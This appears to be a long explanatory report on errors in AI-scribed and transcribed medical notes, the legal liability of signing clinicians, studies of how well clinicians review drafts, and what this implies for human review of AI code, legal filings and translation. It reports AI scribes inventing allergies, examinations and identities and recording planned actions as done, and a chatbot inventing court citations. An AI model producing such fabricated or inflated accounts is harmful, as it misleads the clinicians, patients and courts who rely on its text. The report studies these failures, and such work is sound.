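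Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Trends*, analysed about 51,000 closed malpractice claims and found nine, or about one in 5,700, in which speech recognition errors had contributed to a patient's injury, though the number was rising. They also found claims that involved careless documentation, but couldn't tell how many had started with a speech recognition error. Insurers' files probably understate how often wrong text contributes to harm, because few lawyers would go to great lengths over a smaller claim.

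A physician is therefore unlikely to be sued over any particular note. If 8 percent of notes have a clinically significant error, as in the signed notes from 2016, a physician who signs 20 notes a day on 230 days a year signs about 370 such notes a year. Hardly any of them will lead to a claim. A lawsuit may be ruinous, but the risk is too small to give a busy physician much reason to read the next note more slowly.

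### What a signature means

American hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, must follow federal rules on medical records. The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), explains what a valid signature requires in its *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009). The hospital must have a method that makes each author take a specific action to verify that an entry is theirs and is accurate.

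Under the guidelines, physicians also can't approve a note before someone has transcribed it, because they can't review text that doesn't exist yet. A hospital can't treat a note as approved just because the physician didn't object within a set time, and it must be able to show that the physician approved the entry after it was created. In Juno's case, the order was signed before the dose was added, so the signature didn't show that the doctor had approved 80 units.

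Medicare also requires signatures before it pays. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark that shows "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". If a scribe writes the note, the physician signs it but doesn't have to record who transcribed it. CMS updated this document in July 2025. According to LeadingAge's *CMS clarifies Medicare signature requirements*, the new version says clinicians must also sign records transcribed by AI or dictation software.

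Whoever signs a note is responsible for it, however the text was made. This rule is simple to administer because a claims reviewer can see whether a note is signed, though not whether anyone read it. If a record other than an order is missing a signature, Medicare accepts a later statement from its author. That statement can settle a billing question, but it can't show that the physician checked the note before a colleague relied on it.

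These rules don't decide who is negligent. An injured patient still has to prove that someone fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. But a signature makes it hard for a physician to disown the text. Colin Luke, a health lawyer, warned in *Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* (Birmingham Medical News, 2013) that a physician whose signature was added by mistake or with a simple keystroke would have "great difficulty" showing that they hadn't meant what the note said. The physician could also be personally liable for billing errors that resulted from the note.

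Legal proceedings often begin many years after treatment, according to *Dictated but not read* (2016), advice from the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which defends doctors in legal cases. By the time of a trial, the physician may have forgotten the patient, and an accurate record is then often their best defence. A physician who says their own record is wrong may make things worse, because a court can hold this against them.

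### Disclaimers

Some physicians mark their notes "dictated but not read" instead of checking them, to warn other clinicians that they haven't reviewed the transcription. Colleagues can then use a note sooner, while the author's review is still pending. But the author may never review it, and the warning and any errors then stay in the record.

CMPA says an error in an unread note could expose several people to a claim. The dictating physician knows that colleagues will rely on the note, so a court could hold them to a high standard. The court would probably ask how long the note went unread and why, and is unlikely to accept administrative convenience as a reason. The transcriptionist will probably bear some responsibility. A colleague who acted on the note despite the warning that it was unread might also be sued.

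A risk consultant writing for Medical Economics describes how a patient's lawyer could use the warning in court. The lawyer could cite it as evidence that the report's author was hasty or inattentive, then ask the colleague why they relied on a report they knew might be wrong. The warning may therefore harm both physicians' defence.

The other common disclaimer says that speech recognition software may have introduced errors. An example quoted by The Joint Commission tells readers to "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred." The note's author was better placed to do this than the reader, who didn't hear the dictation and may never have met the patient. Even the physicians who dictated the 2016 notes removed only 17 percent of the wrong numbers that transcriptionists had missed.

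Reviewers can't use context to catch an error that leaves no trace in the text. In one emergency department, a physician dictated that a patient with an infected arm had missed her period, and the software took "period" as an instruction to insert a full stop. The patient came back the next day and received an antibiotic that is unsafe in pregnancy. Even a careful reader of the first note would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

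Medicare's contractors don't accept disclaimers about transcription errors as an excuse. Horty Springer, an American law firm that advises hospitals, quotes guidance from the contractor WPS on phrases such as "I am not responsible for errors due to transcription". WPS says that providers are responsible for their documentation and that disclaimers "do not remove that responsibility."

Horty Springer goes further, saying disclaimers probably increase the risk of liability because a patient's lawyer can argue that the physician was too busy to check the note or didn't care. Jeffery Woods of the malpractice insurer SVMIC gives similar advice, according to AAPC, a trade body for medical coders. Beaumont, a hospital system in Michigan, told its doctors that a disclaimer offers them no legal protection and draws attention to possible errors.

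The advice is consistent, but little case law supports it. For how lawyers see disclaimers, Horty Springer relies on a post on an internet message board for transcriptionists. The poster had asked some attorneys and reported that those who defend doctors didn't want the disclaimer, while those who sue them "LOVED the idea". Neither Horty Springer nor CMPA cites a ruling in which a court gave a disclaimer any weight, for or against the physician. They infer from the rules on signatures that a disclaimer won't protect a physician, and their view that it does harm is a prediction about how juries will react.

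A temporary warning on an unread note is at least more useful to the reader than a standard sentence on every note. CMPA advises physicians to avoid putting unread notes in the record but, if they must, to mark them and review them at the first opportunity. It tells readers to contact the author if an error could have serious consequences. A standard disclaimer can't prompt readers to do that, because no one can call the author about every note.

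Even a specific warning can get lost when someone copies the text. Juno's summary was unsigned, which should have alerted the nurse that the doctor hadn't approved it. Once the nurse wrote the dose on the signed form, the rehabilitation facility couldn't see where it came from.

### Notes written by AI scribes

Courts have not settled who is liable for a mistake in an AI scribe's note. In September 2026, *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady that this "doesn't mean there are zero".

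The lack of cases is weak evidence that scribes are safe. Juno's family waited four years and nine months from her death to the verdict. At that pace, a case about a death in early 2024, when scribes were still new, would reach a verdict in late 2028. Many claims also settle in private, as most of the Alabama defendants eventually did.

In the meantime, the experts Brady interviewed expect clinicians to answer for errors in their notes whether or not they used AI. Some insurers seem comfortable with that arrangement. An undated article in The Hospitalist says that malpractice policies did not specify AI coverage. One insurer's representative told the magazine that the company "should be okay" with the risk if a clinician it had already vetted and insured was "in the loop". That reasoning depends on how well the clinician reviews the notes.

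Other insurers are more cautious. Laurette Côté of ProAssurance told Risk & Insurance that there is no single framework for AI in health care, so organisations have to deal with overlapping legal requirements. *Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Healthcare*, guidance from MedPro, another malpractice insurer, advises customers to check vendor contracts for indemnification clauses, which shift liability by having one party agree to cover the other's losses. A medical practice that agrees to indemnify the vendor may have to pay for harm caused by the vendor's software.

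CMPA expects a transcriptionist who makes a negligent error to share the responsibility, and the Alabama jury held transcription companies liable for their errors. A physician who uses an AI scribe has no transcriptionist to share the blame. The vendor could share it instead, but its contract may be written to prevent this.

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI scribes. Medicare's 2025 update requires the clinician's signature on AI-transcribed records, as it does on other records. Physicians Practice (2026) argues that federal hospital rules on complete records, confidentiality and safe care also apply when an AI scribe writes the note, which gives the hospital duties of its own.

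In England, the manufacturer may have duties too. NHS England's April 2025 guidance distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that uses generative AI to summarise it. The second kind probably counts as a medical device, so its maker has to meet the safety rules for devices. According to the guidance, NHS organisations may still be liable for claims arising from the use of an AI scribe.

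### Does the signer take the blame for the system?

A signer can end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how the human closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it. She compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the blame they take protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

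A clinician who signs machine-written notes fits this description in several ways. The hospital chooses the software, sets the workload and decides whether to pay for a transcriptionist. The vendor determines how often the draft is wrong and whether the clinician can replay the recording. The clinician usually controls only how carefully they read. Careful reading can't reveal a wrong number that looks plausible, and replaying the recordings isn't realistic, because 20 consultations of 15 minutes each would take five hours a day.

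If the physician who signs a note takes all the blame for its errors, the hospital and the vendor have less reason to prevent them. A hospital that dismisses its transcriptionists saves their wages, while any claim over a missed error may name the physician.

The Juno case partly supports Elish's argument. Suspicion first fell on whoever had given the insulin, and it took a determined lawyer to trace the error back to the companies. But the jury then held the organisations responsible. The doctor might have been in a much worse position if they had signed the summary without noticing the 80, because the hospital could have argued that the doctor had approved the dose.

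The Juno case is also a good argument for a single accountable signer. Three companies and a nurse handled the dose, and each could assume that someone else had checked it. No one who knew the correct dose read the summary before the hospital used it. If the hospital had required the doctor's approval before releasing any dose, the doctor would have had a chance to see that eight had become 80. A named signer also gives pharmacists and nurses someone to call when they doubt a dose.

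In the 2016 notes, signers caught about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. Without a duty to sign, they would presumably have read less and caught fewer.

Even when only one person signs a note, others can share liability for its errors. A physician who signs a note with a visible blank in it, or with a dose they would never prescribe, can fairly be held responsible, because reading the note would have revealed the error. If the error was a plausible wrong number and the hospital kept no recording, more of the responsibility belongs to the hospital. If the software regularly drops the word "no" and the vendor knows it, some belongs to the vendor. Courts can already divide responsibility this way if someone traces the error to its source, but an indemnification clause can require the vendor's customer to pay the vendor's share.

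## Checking notes written by AI scribes

A clinician who checks an AI scribe's note has a different job from a transcriptionist, because the draft is a summary with no single correct wording. In a consultation, two people interrupt each other and change their minds. The summary keeps only some of what they say, and the clinician has to judge whether it keeps the right things.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then chose a wrist brace instead, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", but the scribe's note read "Thumb spica applied".

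Speech recognition would have put both remarks in the draft, and a transcriptionist could have seen the correction and applied it. The summary kept the abandoned plan and left out the correction, so the clinician sees an ordinary sentence about a device they did mention. To catch the error, they have to remember changing their mind, perhaps several patients later. With a transcript, they could find the correction, but only if they read past the first mention of the splint. Some of the faulty notes contradicted themselves in the plan section, which could alert a careful reader. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested made this mistake, but only in one consultation, so it isn't clear how common it is.

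Some omissions occur before the software writes the summary, when speech recognition loses the patient's answer. Atiku and colleagues cite tests in which speech recognition from Google and Amazon got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90 percent of the time. If a patient answers a question about allergies with "uh-uh," the scribe may miss important information.

### How many drafts contain errors

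Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026. None involved real patients. They included 57 British primary care consultations with actors, 45 simulated American appointments and 40 conversations that the team wrote. One scribe produced two styles of note, which made 565 notes in all. Language models then looked for errors in three steps:

1. One model went through every note 12 times, usually looking for one kind of error, and proposed 13,678 errors.
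2. It discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies compared each remaining claim with the transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements.

This left 618 findings in 177 notes. Several passes often found the same error, so the team estimates there were about 265 distinct errors.

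| Scribe | Notes | Notes with a verified error | Findings per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 282 | 21.3% | 0.5 |
| B | 141 | 40.4% | 1.5 |
| C | 142 | 42.3% | 1.9 |
| All | 565 | 31.3% | 1.1 |

The table isn't a fair ranking. Scribe A received written transcripts, so it couldn't make speech recognition errors, while B and C worked from audio.

The models graded 77 percent of the findings as critical, meaning the error could plausibly affect treatment or safety. Earlier steps had already removed most of the trivial errors, so this percentage doesn't apply to scribe errors in general.

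The overall rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. The team took 115 of the notes and compared the results under different instructions:

| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 96.5% |

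"One note in three" is therefore near the low end of what the same notes could support. Two clinicians also checked samples without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 32 of 33 verified findings, but they judged all 13 rejected claims they saw to be real errors too. Either the models were too strict or the clinicians tended to accept whatever someone had flagged.

Some of the errors might not occur in a hospital, because the scribes had no access to the patient records that would normally supply names and dates. Not counting invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3 to 24.8 percent. The researchers work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, although they didn't use its products in the study.

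Physicians reported fewer serious problems in a live trial at the University of California, Davis. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 volunteers assessed AI drafts of their own notes in July and August 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18 percent omitted something the physician would have included, 11.5 percent contained invented information and 9.3 percent misused something from the visit. Nineteen drafts (5.3 percent) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

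These physicians could report only the errors they noticed. A physician who had forgotten a symptom by the time they read the draft wouldn't have noticed that it was missing. The physicians were also early adopters, who may have been more forgiving than their colleagues.

The studies disagree about what share of errors are omissions. Fox and colleagues cite three earlier audits in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of errors, while their own figure is 23 percent. Their method explains much of the gap. Leaving a fact out is easier to defend than inventing one, and the models accepted only 6 percent of proposed omissions, compared with 25 percent of proposed inventions. The results are closer when counted by note, with a verified omission in 15.4 percent of Fox's notes, compared with Taylor's 18 percent.

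Officials in Ontario tested 20 AI scribes and found that every one made errors. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), 45 percent of the vendors' products invented content and 30 percent left information out. These are percentages of vendors, not notes, so a product that made one mistake counts the same as one that made many. The results apply only to products available up to the summer of 2025. JMIR reports that physicians objected to the audit.

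### What the errors look like

Five groups account for more than half of the 618 findings in Fox's study. The counts below are the team's estimates of distinct errors.

| Error | Distinct errors | Scribes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 49 | A, B, C | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 47 | A, B, C | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
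| Diagnosis left out | 32 | A | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
| Invented date | 20 | B, C | "Yesterday" became a specific date |
| Examination that never happened | 13 | B, C | A note of a telephone call described a rash as an examination finding |

Only someone who knows how the consultation took place would doubt what the note says about the rash. A colleague who reads it later has no reason to suspect that the clinician never saw the rash.

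Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. One note listed a heart tracing as done that day, although the patient still had to book it. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. All three scribes made this type of error, and the models graded 44 of the 46 findings as critical.

Many invented details filled gaps in the recording. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack. AHDI told transcriptionists never to guess and to leave a visible blank instead. If an AI scribe did the same, the clinician could easily see what was missing and fill it in. Fox's team didn't count how often the scribes marked a gap instead of filling it.

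Patients in England have found similar errors in their own records. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected 44 accounts from the public, several of which described mistakes the health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in health care, recognised a wrong diagnosis in a summary and got it corrected.

The findings drew wide attention at the end of August. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient who was wrongly informed that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because the scribe had dropped "null" from "null demyelination". Another note included an instruction for the patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine.

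The 44 accounts show that some errors get past the clinician, but they can't show how often scribes make mistakes, because people chose whether to send in their stories. Patients can notice a drug they never took, but few would recognise a wrong test result. Healthwatch England also polled 4,039 adults, and 69 percent said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text.

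### What clinicians do with the drafts

Regulators are relying on clinicians to check these notes. Fox and colleagues report that Britain's medicines regulator published guidance in July 2026 under which a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. NHS England's guidance of April 2025 had suggested that such a scribe was a medical device.

Clinicians edit most notes before signing, but often only lightly. At Davis, the scribe's vendor measured the editing of 960 notes. Clinicians changed 9 percent of the words in the median note and left 14.9 percent of the notes unchanged. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent of words changed. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found that editing varied more between individuals than between specialties,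 and that a small group changed very little.

The percentage of a draft that was edited doesn't prove whether the reviewer checked it carefully. A good draft needs few changes, and many edits concern style or length rather than facts. The percentage also doesn't measure importance, since adding one "not" can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

The kinds of edit give some idea of what clinicians notice:

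- **Judgement:** *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that editing was heaviest in the assessment and plan, where physicians explain what they think is wrong and what they will do. Some used the scribe only for sections they considered more reliable.
- **Certainty:** *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text, they added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them. This suggests that some drafts sounded too sure.
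- **Missing text:** In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to drafts with a median length of 168 and deleted none. The drafts may have contained little that was false, or the doctors may have been better at noticing gaps than inventions.

Reviews are short compared with the conversations they cover. Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, timed clinicians in Catalan primary care. On average, review took 15.2 percent of the length of the consultation, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit. The real average may be lower, because the researchers excluded reviews of less than ten seconds as probable misuse of the timer, though they also excluded very long ones. Clinicians in simulations took longer, averaging 4.5 minutes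 per draft, according to *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other health care.

Physicians accept more of an AI scribe's text after months of use. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, followed the introduction of the scribe Abridge at a large American health network. Physicians kept the AI note in only 29 percent of recorded sessions, but when they did, they left 83 percent of its text unchanged on average. Compared with their first month, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep a note after two to five months, and 12 points more likely after six to 12 months. They also left more of the text unchanged and rated the notes slightly higher.

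Aslim and colleagues think physicians learned to conduct consultations in a way that suited the scribe. Abridge may also have improved its software. But growing automation complacency would produce the same pattern, and researchers can't tell from the acceptance figures which explanation is right. To find out, they would have to count the errors in drafts and signed notes early on and again a year later. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes as an early warning that physicians are checking less.

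### How many errors clinicians sign

None of these studies counted the errors left in signed scribe notes. Fox and colleagues tested only drafts, and they say the obvious next step is to study what clinicians catch.

*For the record* says that human review makes a meaningful difference, citing a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. These figures match those for the 2016 dictated notes from Boston and Colorado, where transcriptionists with access to the audio made most of the corrections. Expecting the same reduction from a clinician who reads a summary without the audio would be a mistake.

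If physicians leave 14.9 percent of drafts untouched, as at Davis, and those drafts are as likely to contain a verified error as the average draft in Fox's study, then roughly 4.7 percent of all signed notes are unedited drafts with such an error. Physicians probably leave the better drafts alone, which would lower the figure. Counting the errors they miss in drafts they do edit would raise it.

Editing may not remove the errors that matter most. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed simulated patients and wrote the notes, and physicians reviewed its work. The physicians believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40 percent of instances, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits. However, the physicians hadn't been present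 at the interviews, so they had less information than a clinician checking a scribe's notes.

*AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a major review which found that health systems measured user satisfaction with the scribes but neglected patient safety. Researchers in Edinburgh examined 27 papers and also found little evidence on the risks, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). The University of Edinburgh (2026) adds that scribes may leave out patients' own stories, which could further disadvantage people who already struggle to be heard. An error count based on drugs and diagnoses wouldn't detect those omissions.

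### What scribes save

AI scribes save clinicians some time, but much less than advertised. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts Microsoft's claim of five minutes saved per consultation with a study of 332 physicians who used Abridge. Their time per note fell from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes, a saving of 57 seconds (95 percent confidence interval 29 to 85). The study compared note times before and after Abridge was introduced, so other changes may have contributed.

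Better evidence comes from a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. It assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's scribe, its competitor Nabla or their usual methods. HealthDay (2025) reports that scribes may reduce documentation time and improve physicians' well-being. But the physicians reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically and didn't strongly agree that the notes were as good as their own.

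The largest comparison covered 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, about a fifth of whom adopted a scribe. According to HealthDay (2026), adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation (about two minutes per hour of scheduled appointments) and roughly half an extra visit a week. According to RheumNow, clinicians who used the scribe for more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32 percent used it that often. Time spent on records outside working hours didn't differ significantly. Clinicians weren't randomly assigned, so adopters may have differed from the rest.

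Aslim and colleagues found a bigger effect on output. Access to the scribe raised physicians' billable work by about 20 percent, through five or six more appointments a month and more complex cases. If the hospital fills the time saved with more patients, physicians also have more notes to check.

These time savings depend on quick reviews. A physician who saves 57 seconds per note loses all of that time by spending one more minute comparing the draft with the transcript, so a hospital that counts on the savings has a reason not to ask for closer checking. Even without saving time, the physician may prefer using the scribe because it lets them look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

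### Compared with notes people write

Clinicians also forget things and write down things that didn't happen, so an AI scribe's error rate means little without a clinician error rate to compare it with. Fox's main study had no human-written notes for comparison. Healthwatch England concluded that it was unclear whether AI scribes made more or fewer errors than clinicians.

Human notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes in the largest direct comparison of quality. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that 30 raters scored notes on five standard cases from 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, without knowing which were which. The raters used a version of a common quality scale that can be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency notes in which two raters' scores on the original scale had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect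 agreement.

A study by an AI scribe company found invented content in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes on the same visits. Its product did worse even though the company had an interest in a good result. But reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note, so a trivial invented detail counted as much as a false diagnosis.

Human notes look much worse when a model checks them against everything said in the consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a model to check 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, and all 98 differed materially from the transcript. The British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each and the American ones 7.1. In the British notes, the most common discrepancies were missing facts. Clinicians also recorded tentative statements as certain, as when "i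 think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

That 100 percent can't fairly be compared with the 31.3 percent for scribes, because the checks on the human notes were much less strict. A lenient review of the scribes' notes found errors in 96.5 percent of them. A clinician may also leave out a fact deliberately because it doesn't matter. A fair test would apply the same standard to both kinds of note from the same consultations and count the errors after the clinician has signed.

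### Links, recordings and second checks

Some AI scribes let the clinician check a sentence against its source. In Abridge, a physician can highlight any part of the note to see the matching passage of the transcript, which makes it practical to check a doubtful dose without replaying the visit. Aslim and colleagues don't report how often physicians use this feature.

A link helps most with invented content, because the clinician can see that nothing in the conversation supports it. It is less reliable for the thumb splint, because a link to the first mention would seem to confirm the mistake unless the passage also included the correction. Like the links in Epic's summaries, it doesn't reveal omissions. Reading the whole transcript would reveal them, but that takes time.

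The transcript can also be wrong. Abridge reports a word error rate of 12.7 percent on its own test conversations, though it recognised 97 percent of the medical terms. If the software transcribes a drug name wrongly, the note will match the transcript, and a reviewer can find the error only by listening to the recording. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings for 30 days. That is long enough for the physician's review, but the recording may be gone by the time a patient first reads the note at their next appointment.

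A second model can check every note, and such models are good at finding false statements. Abridge says its checker detected 97 percent of unsupported claims in internal tests, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The checker then corrects or removes these claims before the physician sees the draft.

Models have much more trouble detecting omissions than added or altered text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether a model scored the faulty note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered text but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the question didn't solve the problem. People may have less of this weakness, since physicians in one study the team cites caught planted omissions about as often as planted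 factual errors.

Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. If 15.4 percent of notes have an omission, as in the team's study of scribes, then in 1,000 notes the method would correctly flag 38, wrongly flag 23, and miss 116 that are incomplete. A physician might well tolerate that many false alarms, especially since each flag names the missing fact. But a note without a flag could still be incomplete. The researchers also found that the method needs new settings before it works on real scribes' notes.

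Fox and colleagues recommend that clinicians check the allergies and doses, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, whether an examination took place, and whether the note describes planned actions as already done. This takes less time than checking every sentence, but no one has tested whether clinicians who follow the list catch more errors.

Some services have brought back a human editor. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a programme in Massachusetts in which AI drafts the note and a remote scribe reviews and finalises it, much as transcriptionists did with speech recognition drafts. In a study from the second half of 2024, clinicians in the programme did less work after hours, finished more notes on time and brought in more money. The study's main outcomes didn't include accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the remote scribes catch errors that physicians would miss.

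## What the record implies for human review of other AI output

Anyone who relies on people to check AI output needs to know how many errors the drafts contain and what share of them the reviewer catches.

errors that remain = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate)

Better software reduces the errors in the draft, but weaker review can cancel the gain. In the 2016 notes from Boston and Colorado, Zhou and colleagues counted 4.25 clinically significant errors per 1,000 words of draft. Transcriptionists removed 91.2 percent of them, which left about 0.37. Suppose new software makes a quarter as many errors, and a hospital dismisses its transcriptionists because the drafts look so good. If the physicians who take over catch 49 percent of the errors, as physicians did in 2016, about 0.54 per 1,000 words remain, so the finished notes contain more errors than before.

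To break even, the new drafts can contain only this share of the old errors:

break-even share = (1 − old catch rate) / (1 − new catch rate) = 0.088 / 0.512 = 17 percent

This is an illustration and not a forecast, because the 49 percent comes from physicians who saw only what transcriptionists had missed. They would probably catch a larger share of the errors in raw drafts. On the other hand, the comparison ignores the physician who signed after the transcriptionist. Together, those two reviewers left only 4.5 percent of the significant errors, which is harder to match:

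| Catch rate of a physician working alone | Break-even share, compared with the transcriptionist | Break-even share, compared with transcriptionist and physician |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 17% | 9% |
| 70% | 29% | 15% |
| 80% | 44% | 22% |
| 90% | 88% | 45% |

Even a physician who caught 90 percent of errors working alone would need drafts with less than half as many errors as before to match the two reviewers. The calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays the same as drafts improve, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

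### What made transcription editing work

Five conditions probably helped transcriptionists check drafts. They could check each draft against the recording, an independent source. They were trained, and someone else had dictated the text. The text was only about 500 words long, and its words either matched the recording or didn't. Their employers paid them to check it, and auditors rechecked some of their work.

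The strongest evidence is for giving reviewers the recording, because physicians without it left most of the wrong numbers and missing words uncorrected. Some evidence also supports using a separate reviewer, since errors rose in one radiology department after transcriptionists stopped correcting the drafts. The case for pay and audits is weaker, because paying by the line also rewarded skimming and a 1 percent audit could miss a careless editor for months. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so an organisation that meets only some of them can't calculate how much it loses by leaving out the rest.

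Other uses of AI meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Code | Legal filings | Translation | Decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source | Tests and a specification, if someone wrote them | Published laws and cases | The original text | Often none at the time |
| Trained, separate reviewer | Often only the developer who used the AI | The opponent and the judge, after filing | A professional translator | A trained official, who also makes the decision |
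| Bounded text | If the change is small | Citations, but not arguments | Yes | A short score with hidden reasons |
| Paid time | Competes with writing code | Competes with other cases | Yes, it is the job | Depends on the caseload |
| Audit | Failures in use reveal some errors | Opponents look for errors | Easy to do on a sample | Hard, because some outcomes never become known |

### Code

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program as a "pull request", which colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it. AI agents now write entire pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Sixty-one percent had no recorded review, and 59 percent of the rest had comments only from other AI agents. A person therefore took part in reviewing about 16 percent of the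 total.

That figure is less alarming when compared with the rate for human code. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of the human ones. But about 26 percent of human comments on the agents' code were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2 percent on human code. Many of the other comments may have involved little checking, because Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review.

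Human review of agents' code also seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the usual level for human code. But for 40.1 percent of the agents' changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had called on the agent. The equivalent figure for human code was 21.5 percent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the developer who called on the agent counts as a reviewer.

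A developer who reviews code they asked an AI to write is like a physician who corrects their own dictation. Both know what they wanted, but nobody else reads the result. The developer may know less than the physician about what the output should contain, because they never had to work out how the code should do its job.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean worse code or more careful reviewers. None of these studies counted the errors that reviewers caught, so there is no figure to compare with the transcriptionists' 91 percent.

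Code has one advantage over a medical note because a reviewer can run it. A good set of tests gives the reviewer an independent source to check the code against, and rerunning them after every change takes little effort. But tests reveal only the failures that someone thought to test for. If the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, the code may pass them and still be wrong.

### Legal filings and translation

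A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists in a minute or two. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers still filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who signed the brief hadn't read any of the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the invented decisions, and the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

We can't tell from one notorious case how often lawyers catch invented citations, because nobody knows how many delete them before filing. The lawyer who signed that filing had a perfect source to check the citations against and didn't use it. A real decision that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one, because the lawyer has to read it, which can use up much of the time the AI saved.

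Translation is the closest match to transcription. Professional post-editors compare a machine translation with the original sentence by sentence, but they still leave errors. According to *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), specialised texts corrected by translators still had an average of 2.6 terminology errors. These made up 32 percent of all errors, which implies about eight errors per text. Experts in language technology corrected the same kind of text with fewer mistakes in language and terminology, but were less precise about the content. Giving a trained reviewer the source is therefore not enough if their training doesn't suit some of the errors.

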